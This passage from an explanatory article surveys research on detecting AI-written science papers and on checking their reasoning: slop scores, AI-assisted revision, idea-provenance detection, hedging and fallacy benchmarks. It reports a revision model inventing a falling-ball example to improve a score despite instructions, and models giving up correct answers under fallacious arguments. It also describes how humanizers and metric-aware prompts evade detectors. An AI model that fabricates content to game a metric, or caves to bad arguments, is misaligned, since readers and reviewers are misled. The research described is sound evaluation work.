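An editor receives papers individually, not in matched pairs. Suppose a conference gets 1,000 submissions, 100 of them AI-generated, and flags those whose combined score is above a cutoff that 5 percent of human papers exceed. At a detection rate of 27.2 percent, it would flag 27 AI papers and miss 73. It would also flag 45 of the 900 human papers, so only about 38 percent of the 72 flagged papers would be AI-generated. Using cross-section references alone, it would flag 65 AI papers and 45 human ones, so 59 percent of the flagged papers would be AI-generated.

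These shares depend heavily on what proportion of submissions are AI papers. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) had Pangram examine samples of submissions to its datasets and evaluations track. Pangram flagged at least 90 percent of the text in 0.8 percent of the 2025 papers and 9.3 percent of the 2026 papers. In the 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, it did so for 42.7 percent. If these were the true shares of AI papers, 4, 36 and 80 percent of the combined score's flags would be correct, respectively.

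But nobody knows the true shares. When the NeurIPS organisers had Pangram judge passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350, the figure for position papers fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent, which would reduce the share of correct flags from 80 to 44 percent. The definition of an AI paper matters at least as much. *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* ("90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance"; Wang Fang, 王方, 2026) reports an estimate that nearly nine in ten biomedical papers from December 2025 contain traces of AI writing, including papers whose authors only used AI to correct their English.

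The false positive rate of 5 percent is probably too optimistic as well, because Oh and colleagues measured it on papers that top venues had accepted, and a conference also receives papers it will reject. If 10 percent of ordinary human submissions exceeded the cutoff, the imaginary conference would flag 90 human papers along with its 27 AI papers, and only 23 percent of the flags would be correct.

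### Provenance, quality or careful editing

Using accepted human papers causes a deeper problem, because the AI papers passed no comparable test. Agents4Science accepted 48 of its 247 papers. FARS released every paper it finished in its first public run, and volunteer reviewers gave them an average of 3.23 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. Of the 140 papers they reviewed, 16 averaged 6. Most pairs in SciSlopBench therefore match a weak AI paper with a strong human one. Any measure that separated weak papers from strong ones would do well on such pairs, even if AI authorship made no difference.

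Oh and colleagues examined this using 1,177 human-written submissions from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, another machine learning conference, which publishes its reviews and decisions. They gave each paper a slop score and converted it into a probability of AI authorship based on the FARS pairs. The probability was 26 percent for papers with an average rating of 2 and fell to 12 percent for those with a rating of 9. In each of the nine years, a rejected paper was more likely than not to have a higher slop score than an accepted one. The prose detectors mostly showed no such pattern, and in most comparisons they rated the accepted papers as more AI-like.

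Authors submitted the papers from 2017 to 2022 before ChatGPT existed, so the slop score must have measured some difference among human-written papers. Reviewers evidently cared about that difference or about something correlated with it. This supports the claim that scientific slop matters. It also counts against using the score to detect AI, because the people wrongly accused would disproportionately be those who wrote weak papers.

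It is less clear whether the score reflects the quality of the research or the care taken in writing it up. Oh and colleagues found that 2026 submissions with more slop received lower ratings for soundness and contribution as well as presentation. This fits both explanations, because authors who make sure that every table has a purpose in the argument probably also run their experiments more carefully, and a reviewer who dislikes a paper may well give it lower ratings on everything.

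The reviews of the FARS papers offer a more direct clue to what was wrong with them. Tang and colleagues report that 92.9 percent of 282 reviews criticized the experiments, for example for using too few datasets or comparing the method with weak alternatives, while only 20.2 percent criticized the writing. None of the six measures counts datasets or comparisons, so the slop score doesn't measure the main weakness of these papers, even though it is good at telling them from human papers.

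On balance, the measures seem to track careful editing more than sound research. Among human authors, careful editing may accompany sound research often enough to be a useful hint, but that could change once an AI system does the editing.

### Improving the score or the paper

Oh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 revise each AI paper for three rounds under several sets of instructions, without changing the experiments or results. General requests to improve the paper left much of the slop in place. They then told the model what the measures count and where the faults were, an approach they call slop-aware revision.

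They compared these approaches with SciSlopHarness, a program that first locates the faults in the manuscript and passes them to the model with advice on how to repair each type. Under this advice, the model may leave a fault alone if the argument doesn't need the missing connection. A second model then compares every changed paragraph with the original manuscript, the experiment records and the code, and restores the old paragraph unless these sources support the new one. The cycle repeats up to three times, and each new round includes the second model's reasons for rejecting earlier edits.

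One of the papers presents a way to make a language model generate text faster. Its conclusion mentions the speedup and says that the method works for a wide range of threshold settings. A table elsewhere in the paper supports the claim about the threshold, but no other section refers to it. Slop-aware revision added references to three sections, three tables and two figures to the conclusion, most of which only tell readers where to look. SciSlopHarness added a single reference, next to the claim about the threshold, and explained that, in the table, every setting of 32 or more beats the standard method. Readers can then see which evidence supports the claim and check it.

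Slop-aware revision caused worse problems in other papers. In one, it removed a repeated sentence along with its four citations, so the text no longer credited the earlier work. In another, which had no concrete example, the model made one up about a falling rubber ball, despite being told not to fabricate anything. That paper's evidence gap score improved from 1 to a perfect 0. SciSlopHarness instead added a statement that the paper shows no individual cases and bases its claims on aggregate scores.

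Oh and colleagues compared the approaches by adding up how far the average revised paper was from the average human paper on each of the six measures.

| Version of the AI papers | Total distance from the human averages |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.780 |
| Best general revision | 1.395 |
| Slop-aware revision | 2.307 |
| SciSlopHarness | 0.519 |

Slop-aware revision leaves papers furthest from human ones because it overshoots, giving them far less slop than human papers on three of the measures. SciSlopHarness leaves a distance 63 percent smaller than the best general revision does, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair. Only SciSlopHarness could edit diagrams, and it also benefited because Oh and colleagues gave papers half credit for admitting that they contained no example. On cross-section references, macro redundancy and citation isolation, where neither advantage applies, the distance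 is still 53 percent smaller.

The sizes of these distances are puzzling, however. Slop-aware revision ended 0.40 below the human average on macro redundancy. A share can't be negative, so on average at least 40 percent of the sentences in the accepted human papers would have to be recycled from earlier sections. Either good papers contain far more repetition than readers notice, or the distances are not on the scale that the definition implies.

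Oh and colleagues also tested SciSlopHarness with parts removed. Without the review step, it brought the papers closer to the human averages than the complete version did, with a distance of 0.11 instead of 0.17. But its revisions were less trustworthy, because in 23 percent of rounds it broke a rule meant to preserve the content, such as the rule against dropping reported numbers or cited works. The complete version never broke these rules.

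If a journal screened papers for slop, authors could pass by using a prompt that lists the six measures. An editor might respond by also treating unusually low scores as suspicious, since slop-aware revision far overshoots the human average, but that would work only until authors learned to stop near it. Authors who repair their papers honestly would also pass, even if an AI did all of the research. Oh and colleagues accept this because they consider a repair valuable even when it weakens the evidence of AI authorship.

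An editor may find the list of located faults more useful than the score. For instance, if no other section of a paper refers to a table, a reviewer can ask the authors which claim the table supports and then check whether it does.

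## Detecting AI-generated ideas after the wording is removed

A person who did the research but let an AI write the paper may get the same slop score as someone who left everything to the AI. To tell them apart, an editor would have to know the idea provenance, meaning who came up with the ideas.

In August 2026, the AI-text detector Pangram classified a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, argued that what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that estimates whether a text's ideas came from an AI. It gave a probability of 98.3 percent that the op-ed's ideas did, but this is a prediction and doesn't show how Druckenmiller worked.

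### From web page to outline

Nobody has a large collection of documents with reliable records of who came up with each idea. Rajendhran and colleagues worked around this by starting with labels about wording and then removing the wording.

1. They collected about a million English web documents of at least 500 words that Pangram had judged either entirely human or entirely AI-generated. They assumed that the ideas in each document came from the same source as the words, and left out documents with mixed authorship.
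2. A language model reduced each document to an outline, usually of 12 to 16 items. Each item has a short description of its content and a discourse role, such as "evidence" or "rebuttal". The roles resemble Swales' steps, but each of eight kinds of document has its own list, and the list for academic writing has 52.
3. Another model call paraphrased the outline without access to the document, to remove any phrases that the outline had copied.
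4. They trained a language model, IdeaLens, to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline.

In the yeast introduction, the sentence "Neither study compared cultures of a single strain" might become the item "Gap: earlier work did not hold the strain constant" and then, after paraphrasing, "Gap: previous investigations left genetic background uncontrolled". The final version keeps the idea, but a prose detector would find little of the author's style in it.

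Pangram 4, a newer version of the detector, classified 98.7 percent of the text in a sample of human documents as human, but only 0.3 percent of the text in paraphrased outlines of those documents. IdeaLens still identified which outlines came from human documents, with an AUROC of 0.995.

The researchers also trained a control model, ProseLens, on the same documents and labels, but with the original text as input instead of outlines. Both models started from the same base model, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the outlines. The researchers set each model's cutoff so that 1 percent of 80,000 other human-written documents scored above it.

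### When ideas and words have different authors

The main test, IdeaShift, starts from 500 documents. An AI wrote six new versions of each, from prompts that revealed progressively more of the original's plan. The table gives the percentage of these versions that each detector flagged when a human had written the original.

| What the AI received | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
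| Type of document and subject | 94.9 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 91.1 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Also the themes | 86.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Also the order of discourse roles | 78.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Themes and full outline | 23.6 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 6.8 | 86.5 | 92.4 |

When the original was itself AI-generated, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6 percent of the versions at every level, so it doesn't treat all text from a detailed prompt as human.

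The fall to 6.8 percent is weaker evidence than it appears that IdeaLens can recognise human ideas. Versions from the last prompt kept 99 percent of the items in the original outline, so IdeaLens received almost the same outlines as it did for the human originals, of which it flagged 3.4 percent. The result does show that very little of the AI's wording gets back in when a model extracts the outline, which had been a real worry.

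Examples of the reverse case, where a human writes up an AI's ideas, are harder to collect. Seventeen computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated ones, without seeing the AI's text. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of their stories, Pangram 4 flagged 8 percent, and ProseLens flagged none. With only 50 stories, the true rate for IdeaLens could be between 54 and 79 percent. Names also helped it a little, since AI stories often have characters called Mara and towns called Bellweather. When the researchers replaced the names, IdeaLens's average estimate of the probability that the ideas came from AI fell from 80 to 69 percent.

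Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested detectors on academic abstracts, which is closer to the problem an editor faces. They took abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which humans certainly wrote, and had AI rewrite or regenerate them. IdeaLens flagged 8.2 percent of the AI versions, ProseLens 83.9 percent, and Pangram 4 96.4 percent. After the AI versions were run through a humanizer (software that rewrites text to evade detectors), Pangram 4 flagged only 9 percent. This fits Karr and colleagues' complaint that using detectors penalizes people who use AI legitimately but not people who are willing to cheat with a humanizer.

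However, every idea in that test was human, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly. A smaller test on research proposals included both human and AI ideas. IdeaLens flagged 96 percent of the 97 proposals that an AI wrote from its own ideas, and wrongly flagged 5 of the 48 that an AI wrote from experts' ideas. At those rates, if one in ten AI-written proposals contained AI ideas, about half of the flags would be wrong.

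When ideas and words have the same author, wording is still the better clue. Across 19 evaluations of this kind, IdeaLens had a detection rate of 91.1 percent and a false positive rate of 0.6 percent, compared with 98.9 and 0.7 percent for ProseLens and 97.3 and 0.3 percent for Pangram 4. Discarding the wording also gives little protection against evasion. Humanizers and other attacks lowered the detection rate by 6.4 percentage points for IdeaLens, 10.6 for ProseLens, and 4.9 for Pangram 4. Some of these attacks also change the content, and one humanizer preserved only 43 percent of the outline items.

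### What the outlines give away

Rajendhran and colleagues removed parts of the outline to find out which ones matter. The full outline gave an AUROC of 0.995 on 2,500 test documents. Removing the role labels and putting the items in random order each lowered the AUROC to 0.993. With the role labels alone, it fell to 0.601, not far above guessing.

The figure of 0.601 probably understates how well the roles alone can identify AI-written text, because IdeaLens was trained on outlines with content and then tested on outlines without any. A smaller model trained only on role labels reached 0.913, which fits the finding that AI-written introductions order their moves more uniformly. But at a strict cutoff this model caught only 39 percent of the AI documents, whereas a model of the same kind with full outlines caught about 87 percent.

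The signal lies much more in what a document contains than in how its parts follow one another. The items don't need to be scored together, since the AUROC was still 0.972 when IdeaLens scored each item separately and the researchers averaged the results. Argument is still relevant, because an item's content includes the support the author offers and the limits the author admits.

### Four contrasts between human and AI ideas

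To describe how the content differs, the researchers had a language model compare the items that IdeaLens scored as most human-like with those it scored as most AI-like. After merging duplicates, they had 79 features. A second model then rated 13,616 items from other documents on each feature, and 64 of the 79 clearly differed in the expected direction. The researchers summarize them in four contrasts, which the table illustrates with invented sentences about the yeast study.

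| Contrast | More typical of human ideas | More typical of AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive or universal details | The upper shelf was two degrees warmer, so we compared cultures only within a shelf. | We kept the cultures under carefully controlled conditions to ensure reliable results. |
| Usable or apparent specificity | Cultures in the top quarter for the protein doubled every 90 minutes, and those in the bottom quarter every 120. | Regression analysis revealed a 33 percent improvement in growth dynamics. |
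| Bounded or overextended claims | The pattern held in this strain at 30 °C. | The protein will become a standard target wherever industry uses yeast. |
| Costs kept or erased | Measuring the protein killed the cells, so we could not follow the same cells afterwards. | The method combines accuracy, speed and ease of use. |

Overextended claims bear most directly on soundness, since a claim that goes beyond its evidence is by definition unsupported. To recognise one, a reader has to compare the claim with the evidence. People overextend claims too, as in the headline that presented a correlation between Facebook use and brain structure as cause and effect.

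Details matter when they answer a critical question. For example, the reader learns from the human-like sentence how the researchers dealt with the warmer shelf. The phrase "carefully controlled conditions" would fit any experiment, so the reader can't tell from it whether anyone checked the shelves.

Specific details a reader can use make a claim easier to check, but not more likely to be true. If a paper reports doubling times of 90 and 120 minutes, a reader can calculate that the faster cultures grew a third faster, and can compare both times with those in other studies. If it reports only "a 33 percent improvement," the reader doesn't know what the researchers compared. But a study with invented data could report either result.

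Omitting a method's drawback weakens an argument only if the drawback affects the conclusion. For example, if measuring a protein kills the cells, researchers can't see whether those cells would have grown faster later, which makes it harder to establish the direction of causation. Failing to mention that the method is expensive doesn't weaken the conclusion.

Each feature alone is weak evidence of whether an idea came from a human or an AI. One feature, showing how evidence supports a claim, is close to Toulmin's warrant. An item with this feature gets a more human-like score than an item without it in 65 percent of comparisons, where chance would be 50, and only 8 percent of items have it. Another human-like feature, at 66 percent on the same measure, is including details that serve no purpose, which doesn't indicate sound research. Two models that rated the same items agreed only moderately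 on which features each item had. An editor therefore shouldn't conclude much from a single vague sentence.

### Hedging as a sign of AI or of weak reasoning

Counting hedges such as "may" and "might" would be a convenient way for editors to check for overextended claims, if it worked. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* offer a way to test this. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 submissions received since January 2021, using Pangram to score each abstract for AI writing. Abstracts with higher AI scores contained fewer hedges and less passive voice. They were also more specific, by the researchers' measure, and harder to read.

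Less hedging fits the contrast between bounded and overextended claims. But some of the association may come from Pangram itself, which classifies text by its wording, including hedges.

The finding of more specificity seems to contradict IdeaLens, which associates AI with generic details and useless numbers. The difference probably comes from how the journal's team measured specificity. According to the online appendix to *More Versus Better*, a text gains two points for each number or method word like "regression" and loses one for each vague word like "many". Both specificity examples in the table would therefore get four points, the human-like one for its two doubling times and the AI-like one for "regression" and "33". The measure can't distinguish usable specificity from apparent specificity, so the two findings are compatible.

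The measure of hedging has a similar problem. It counts matches with a list of more than 40 expressions, including "we suggest" and "we argue", but a match doesn't show whether the claim is limited. "The protein may transform every industry that uses yeast" contains a hedge but sets no limit on the claim. "In this strain at 30 °C, cultures with more of the protein grew faster" has no hedge, even though it specifies the strain and temperature to which the result applies.

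Writers also have good reasons to hedge less. EDHEC's *Think differently*, a reply from a French business school, calls less hedging and more specificity desirable to some degree. It also objects that reading ease, the journal team's main measure of writing quality, does not measure argumentative depth. Both points seem right. A researcher with strong evidence should state the result plainly, and counting uses of "may" cannot show whether the evidence is strong.

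Since the release of ChatGPT, editors have rejected 69.6 percent of submissions with an AI score above 70 percent without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7 percent of those with a score below 15 percent. These rates don't show that low hedging is a sign of a weak paper, because the models of rejection that Gartenberg and colleagues report don't include hedging.

The link between AI use and rejection is also uncertain. Among first authors with at least two submissions, going from an AI score of 0 to 1 raised the estimated chance of rejection without review by 25 percentage points. Comparing papers by the same first author reduced the estimate to 5.5 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Authors who rely heavily on AI may also submit weaker papers when they don't use it. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect of 10 or 15 points.

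Hedging alone is a poor indicator of AI authorship or bad reasoning. A reader learns more by checking how the authors limit the claim and whether the evidence supports it within those limits.

### Labels, new models and papers with real data

The labels used to train IdeaLens seem to contain errors, which would limit its accuracy. Of the 263 IdeaShift originals that the older version of Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, Pangram 4 flagged only 73 percent, while IdeaLens flagged 98 percent. Either Pangram 4 misses many AI documents of this kind, or IdeaLens has learned some of the older version's mistakes. Rajendhran and colleagues didn't measure how much the errors matter, but they found that IdeaLens flagged only about 1 in 10,000 web pages from 2019, so the errors haven't caused it to flag much ordinary web text written by humans.

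The verdict is also binary, while researchers and AI systems often develop ideas together. When an AI wrote peer reviews from a human reviewer's notes, IdeaLens gave an average probability of 68.5 percent that the ideas were AI-generated. That sensibly falls between its averages for fully AI-generated reviews (77.1 percent) and human reviews that an AI had polished (4.1 percent), but a yes-or-no verdict hides this intermediate result. Verdicts near the cutoff are also unstable. When the researchers extracted outlines from the same documents five times, nearly half of those close to the cutoff got at least one conflicting verdict.

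IdeaLens is less effective on newer models. It detected 97 percent of stories by five older models, but only 63 percent of those by GPT-6 Astra and 51 percent of those by Claude Fable 5.1. Pangram 4 still caught at least 99 percent. These results cover only fiction, so it is unclear how far detection of newer models' scientific ideas would fall.

Academic writing made up 8.5 percent of the training documents, and some of that may not be research papers. A more serious problem may be that AI text on the web often comes from a short prompt. A model with nothing to report has to be generic, so IdeaLens may partly be detecting this lack of material. Its results on peer reviews are consistent with this. It caught only 68 to 74 percent of AI-generated reviews in three collections, though it caught 92 percent in a fourth. A model that reviews a paper can draw on the paper's details, which may make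 its ideas look more human. A system like FARS, which runs its own experiments, would also have real numbers and failures to write about. None of the evaluations covers papers from such systems.

None of these methods measures soundness either. A human verdict isn't evidence of good reasoning, even though careful readers also look for decisive details and honest limits. An author could ask a model to add a decisive detail, a numerical comparison and a modest limitation to every section. If the study didn't supply them, the model might make them up, as one did with the falling rubber ball when revising a paper to remove slop. IdeaLens could then be more likely to classify the paper as human, even though its evidence had got worse.

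## Classifying fallacies in scientific claims

Fallacy classification is a systematic way to check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. A reviewer finds the step where the conclusion stops following from the evidence and names the kind of error. Because this tests the soundness of the reasoning, it works the same way whether a human or an AI made the claim.

The most detailed work of this kind covers health claims that cite a real study but misrepresent it. In *MISSCI*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the arguments behind 184 such claims, most of them about COVID-19. They worked from articles by HealthFeedback, a fact-checking organization that collaborates with scientists.

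### The premise nobody states

Each reconstruction starts with an accurate premise, a finding from the study that makes the claim plausible, and ends with the claim. At least one fallacious premise, a warrant in Toulmin's terms, connects the two. The argument depends on this premise, but people who make the claim seldom state it.

One claim is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. It rests on an accurate premise, that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus, but other facts in the same study show three gaps between that premise and the claim.

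| Fact in the study | Fallacious premise | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The experiments used cell cultures. | What works in cells works in people, because the body consists of cells. | Composition |
| The virus was SARS-CoV-1. | The virus that causes COVID-19 will behave in the same way. | False equivalence |
| The drug was chloroquine. | Hydroxychloroquine will have the same effect. | False equivalence |

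Anyone who rejects one of these premises can no longer infer the claim from the study. The claim could still be true, since a drug can work even if the argument for it is bad. Only trials in patients could settle whether this one does.

A gap can also have more than one correct label. Another claim, that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit DNA repair, is based on a study that found this effect for the virus's spike protein. The person making the claim may have used "spike protein" for two different things, which is ambiguity, or may have assumed that the viral protein and the vaccine's protein behave alike, which is false equivalence. Either premise fills the gap, so both labels count as correct in Missci.

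### Nine classes of fallacy

The table gives an invented example of each class, based on the yeast study. The shares are out of 454 fallacies in Missci's test set, as counted in *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025).

| Class | Share, % | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacy of exclusion (ignoring contrary evidence) | 27.5 | The claim leaves out that the pattern disappeared at higher temperatures. |
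| False equivalence | 18.7 | Yeast and human cells both have a nucleus, so the protein will speed up human cells too. |
| Causal oversimplification | 16.1 | The protein and the growth rate rise together, so the protein causes growth. |
| Ambiguity | 9.7 | "Growth" means cell division in the study and cell size in the claim. |
| Biased sample | 8.2 | A strain bred for speed shows the pattern, so all yeast does. |
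| Composition or division (confusing part and whole) | 7.3 | Each cell divides faster, so the whole brewery will work faster. |
| Hasty generalization | 7.0 | Three cultures grew faster, so every culture with the protein will. |
| False dilemma | 4.2 | Temperature doesn't explain the difference, so the protein must. |
| Impossible expectations | 1.3 | The protein doesn't explain every difference in growth, so it is irrelevant. |

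Exclusion is the largest class partly because it is a fallback. Every gap depends on some fact that the claim ignores, so the label nearly always fits. Glockner and colleagues did tell their annotators to prefer a more specific label. The annotators' agreement on the class was only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, one annotator found 72.5 percent of the gaps in the final version of an argument. A model's label may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from the annotators' label.

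### How well models find the missing premise

In 2024, Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 the claim, the accurate premise and one revealing fact at a time, and asked for the missing premise and its class. For about 30 percent of the gaps, the class in its first answer was one that the annotators had also chosen, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. From a sample of answers judged by hand, the researchers estimated that, with the better of two prompts, 87 percent of GPT-4's premises would bridge the gap and 50 percent would also have the right class. When GPT-4 received the annotators' premise and only had to classify it, it was right 77 percent of the time, so classifying a fallacy is evidently much easier once the premise has been written down.

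Even the harder task was easier than what a reader faces, because annotators had paraphrased the revealing facts from articles that explain the error. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor, MissciPlus, that replaces the paraphrases with passages from the studies themselves. With five guesses per argument, GPT-4 Turbo filled 33 percent of the gaps using the paraphrases but only 22 percent using the real passages. GPT-4 also accepted more false claims when it had the passages, calling 4 percent of them true without evidence and 27 percent after reading the relevant parts of the study.

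The results were even worse on true claims. When the researchers allowed three older models to answer that a claim contained no fallacy, the models still reported fallacies in 78 to 99 percent of 100 true claims and 85 to 99 percent of the false ones, so a reported fallacy gave almost no information about whether a claim was false.

Poliakov and Shvai have since surpassed these scores by training small models on fallacies that GPT-5 generated from studies in Missci. The best of them, Mistral Small 3.2, reached an F1 score of 0.718 at classifying fallacies, compared with 0.682 for GPT-4 with its best prompt in 2024. But these models were given the fallacious premise, so they did only the easier half of the task.

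In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested more recent models on the 84 false claims in the MissciPlus test set. Each model judged whether a claim was correct and explained why, either from memory or with the full study. The researchers then took one explanation for each claim that a model had rejected after reading the study, and compared the fallacies in it with those in HealthFeedback's review.

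| Model | Rejected from memory, % | Rejected with the full study, % | Fallacies that match the experts', % | Fallacies that match or are otherwise valid, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 75 | 19 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77 | 45 | 12 | 87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 | 73 | 10 | 80 |

All three models rejected fewer false claims when they were given the study that each claim misrepresents. Claude Opus 4.7 called 39 percent of the false claims correct after reading the studies. Differences between the prompts may explain part of this pattern, but GPT-4 showed it too. HealthFeedback's reviews are public, so a model working from memory may recall that a claim is false. When given the study, it also has the accurate premise that makes the claim persuasive.

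The explanations are more encouraging, since most seem to identify a real gap even when they differ from the experts'. But the figures in the last column are probably somewhat too high, because the three models judged their own work and one researcher, who knew which model had written each explanation, reversed some of the automatic rejections. The models also agreed only moderately with one another on the labels, at 0.43 to 0.51 on a scale like the one used for the annotators.

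Ghafoor and colleagues included no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. It's unclear whether these models still find fallacies in nearly everything, as the older ones did.

### Valid arguments that sound fallacious

Some false alarms come from an argument's wording. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) noticed that classifiers trained on news comments tended to flag valid arguments that contained words like "therefore" or "doctor", or had an authoritative tone. This would be a serious defect in a tool for checking papers, since scientists often write "therefore" and cite authorities.

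Singh's remedy was to train a classifier on counterfactual pairs. GPT-4 wrote 703 pairs, each with a valid and a fallacious argument that share the same topic, structure, tone and most of their wording. In one pair, both arguments start from the fact that a man hasn't eaten for 12 hours. The valid one concludes that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one that he must be a terrible guitar player. Because both use the word "so", a classifier can't tell them apart by that word.

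The test had 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of them valid. About 60 percent of the valid ones contained phrases that tend to cause false alarms. The classifier flagged 64 percent of the valid arguments as fallacious when it was trained on the news comments alone, and 26.7 percent when the pairs were added. Its F1 score with the pairs was 85.9 percent, which implies that it still caught about 95 percent of the fallacies. On the original news comments, its F1 score rose by only 0.4 points, so anyone relying on that benchmark would hardly have noticed the problem or the improvement.

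A false positive rate of 26.7 percent is still high. If 10 of 100 inferences in a paper were fallacious, the improved classifier would flag nine or ten of them, along with 24 of the 90 valid ones. The classifier might also do worse on science than on Reddit. It can learn to reject the guitar player example because the conclusion has nothing to do with food, but the hydroxychloroquine claim stays on topic, and its error lies in the difference between two drugs.

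General language models can also mistake valid arguments for fallacious ones. When Singh just asked two Llama models whether each argument had a logical fallacy, they flagged 54 to 74 percent of the valid ones. They did much better with carefully optimized prompts, but few users would write those.

### Fallacies that mislead people and models

Wording can also affect human judges. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite short everyday fallacies to stir an emotion without changing the reasoning. One original argument is that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. The AI version adds an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them play.

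The researchers tested eight models and used the best four to create a set of 1,000 arguments, including 200 originals. They asked people to judge whether an argument was fallacious, which fallacy it contained and how convincing it was. The emotional versions reduced people's accuracy at detecting fallacies by 5.5 percent and their F1 score for identifying the type by 14.5 percent. Both reductions are relative, so a reader who judged 80 of 100 plain arguments correctly would judge about 76 of 100 emotional ones correctly.

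People found the emotional versions only slightly more convincing. They detected fallacies better when they perceived enjoyment in an argument than when they perceived fear or sadness. Part of the overall loss may have occurred because rewriting changed the reasoning in about 11 percent of the arguments in the trial of eight models. Few papers appeal to emotion so openly, but press releases about them sometimes do.

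Fallacious arguments can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by first asking a factual question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. If the model answers correctly (oxygen), the next step is to assert a false answer (silicon) without any argument. If the model doesn't accept the false answer, it receives up to three fallacious arguments for it and has to answer the question again after each one. The full collection has 1,952 questions and 19,492 arguments, each built around one of ten fallacies.

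Llama-3.1-405B resisted three arguments in 57.0 percent of cases when they used a straw man, which misrepresents the opposing view. It resisted in only 29.4 percent when they used equivocation, where a word changes its meaning partway through. Answers that expressed uncertainty counted as resisting, so the share of firm correct answers may have been lower. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more resistant.

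It isn't clear that the fallacies changed the models' answers. One AI invented facts to support each false answer, and a second AI could use these as well as true facts when it wrote the arguments. A model that changed its answer may have accepted an invented fact rather than a bad inference. To separate the two effects, Shen and colleagues would need to compare these arguments with well-reasoned ones that use the same invented facts.

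### Bad inferences and false premises

Fallacy labels don't identify invented facts, because a fallacy is an error in the step from premises to conclusion. One of the arguments for silicon starts from the true premise that sand is mostly silicon dioxide, but wrongly generalizes from sand to the whole crust (and silicon dioxide is more than half oxygen by mass). A classifier could find that error in the text. But suppose the yeast researchers had made up all 60 pairs of measurements and cautiously concluded that the protein and the growth rate rise together in this strain. The conclusion would follow from the reported data, so none of the nine classes would apply.

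Missci has this limit because its method assumes that the cited study is trustworthy. The annotators nevertheless noted a possible credibility problem with the study in 61 of the 184 arguments, most often because the fact-checkers had criticized it or it was a preprint.

Readers can't always detect a bad inference from the text alone. A news story about hydroxychloroquine might not mention that the experiments used cell cultures, and a reader who doesn't look up the study then has no reason to suspect a fallacy of composition. Bad inferences are easier to detect in a paper, because readers can compare its conclusions with its methods and results.

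The most useful output for a reviewer is probably the missing premise, for example "This assumes that human cells respond to the protein as yeast cells do." It works like a critical question, and the authors can answer it with evidence. Using the label "false equivalence" instead can lead to an argument about definitions, on which even trained annotators often disagree.

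## Whether automated reviewers notice faulty research logic

A model that can name the missing premise behind a single claim may still overlook it in a full paper, where nobody has pointed out which claim to check. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted faults in the reasoning of accepted papers and measured whether automated reviews changed. They found no significant change for any of the 12 reviewers. The models were already old when the study appeared in a computational linguistics journal in 2026. Newer reviewers do better, but how much better depends on the model, the instructions and the kind of fault.

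### From method to findings

Dycke and Gurevych describe a paper's research logic as a hierarchy with four levels. The method is the experimental setup, the results are what the experiment produced, the conclusions interpret the results, and the findings present the conclusions as a contribution to science. Their definition of soundness works from the top down:

- A paper is sound only if all its findings are sound.
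- A finding is sound if and only if all the conclusions behind it are sound and jointly support it.
- A conclusion is sound if and only if all the results behind it are sound and jointly support it.
- A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

They also assume that every conclusion or result in a set is necessary, so removing any one would leave the claim above it without enough support.

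Suppose the yeast paper's finding is that, in this strain at about 30 °C, the protein level and the growth rate rise together, and not because one shelf was warmer. This finding depends on two conclusions. The first is that cultures with more of the protein grow faster. The supporting result is that the quarter of the cultures with the most protein doubled every 90 minutes, and the quarter with the least doubled every 120. The second is that the warmer shelf doesn't explain the difference. The supporting result is that the gap was about 30 minutes on each shelf considered separately. Both results come from the same method, measuring protein and growth in 60 cultures on two shelves.

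A reviewer can trace support by starting from a finding and asking, at each step down, what the claim needs and where the paper provides it. This is more demanding than the argument graph measure, which only checks whether a claim's most likely support comes before it. Judging the method takes knowledge of the field, such as how reliably one can measure the protein. The steps between the finding and the method mostly take careful reading, so they are a fair test for a reviewer that has only the paper.

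The definition doesn't specify how much evidence counts as support, which is often what reviewers disagree about. It is also strict, since one overstated minor finding makes the whole paper unsound.

Dycke and Gurevych treat a paper's soundness and convincingness as independent. That is slightly too strong, because good logic helps to convince careful readers, but either can change without the other. Authors also persuade readers with rhetoric, their own credibility and appeals to emotion, none of which are part of the research logic. A famous laboratory could write a gripping introduction to a yeast paper whose finding has no support, and a dull paper could be logically sound. The experiment relies on this distinction, because it damages a paper's logic while leaving the rest as persuasive as before.

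### Three ways to break the chain

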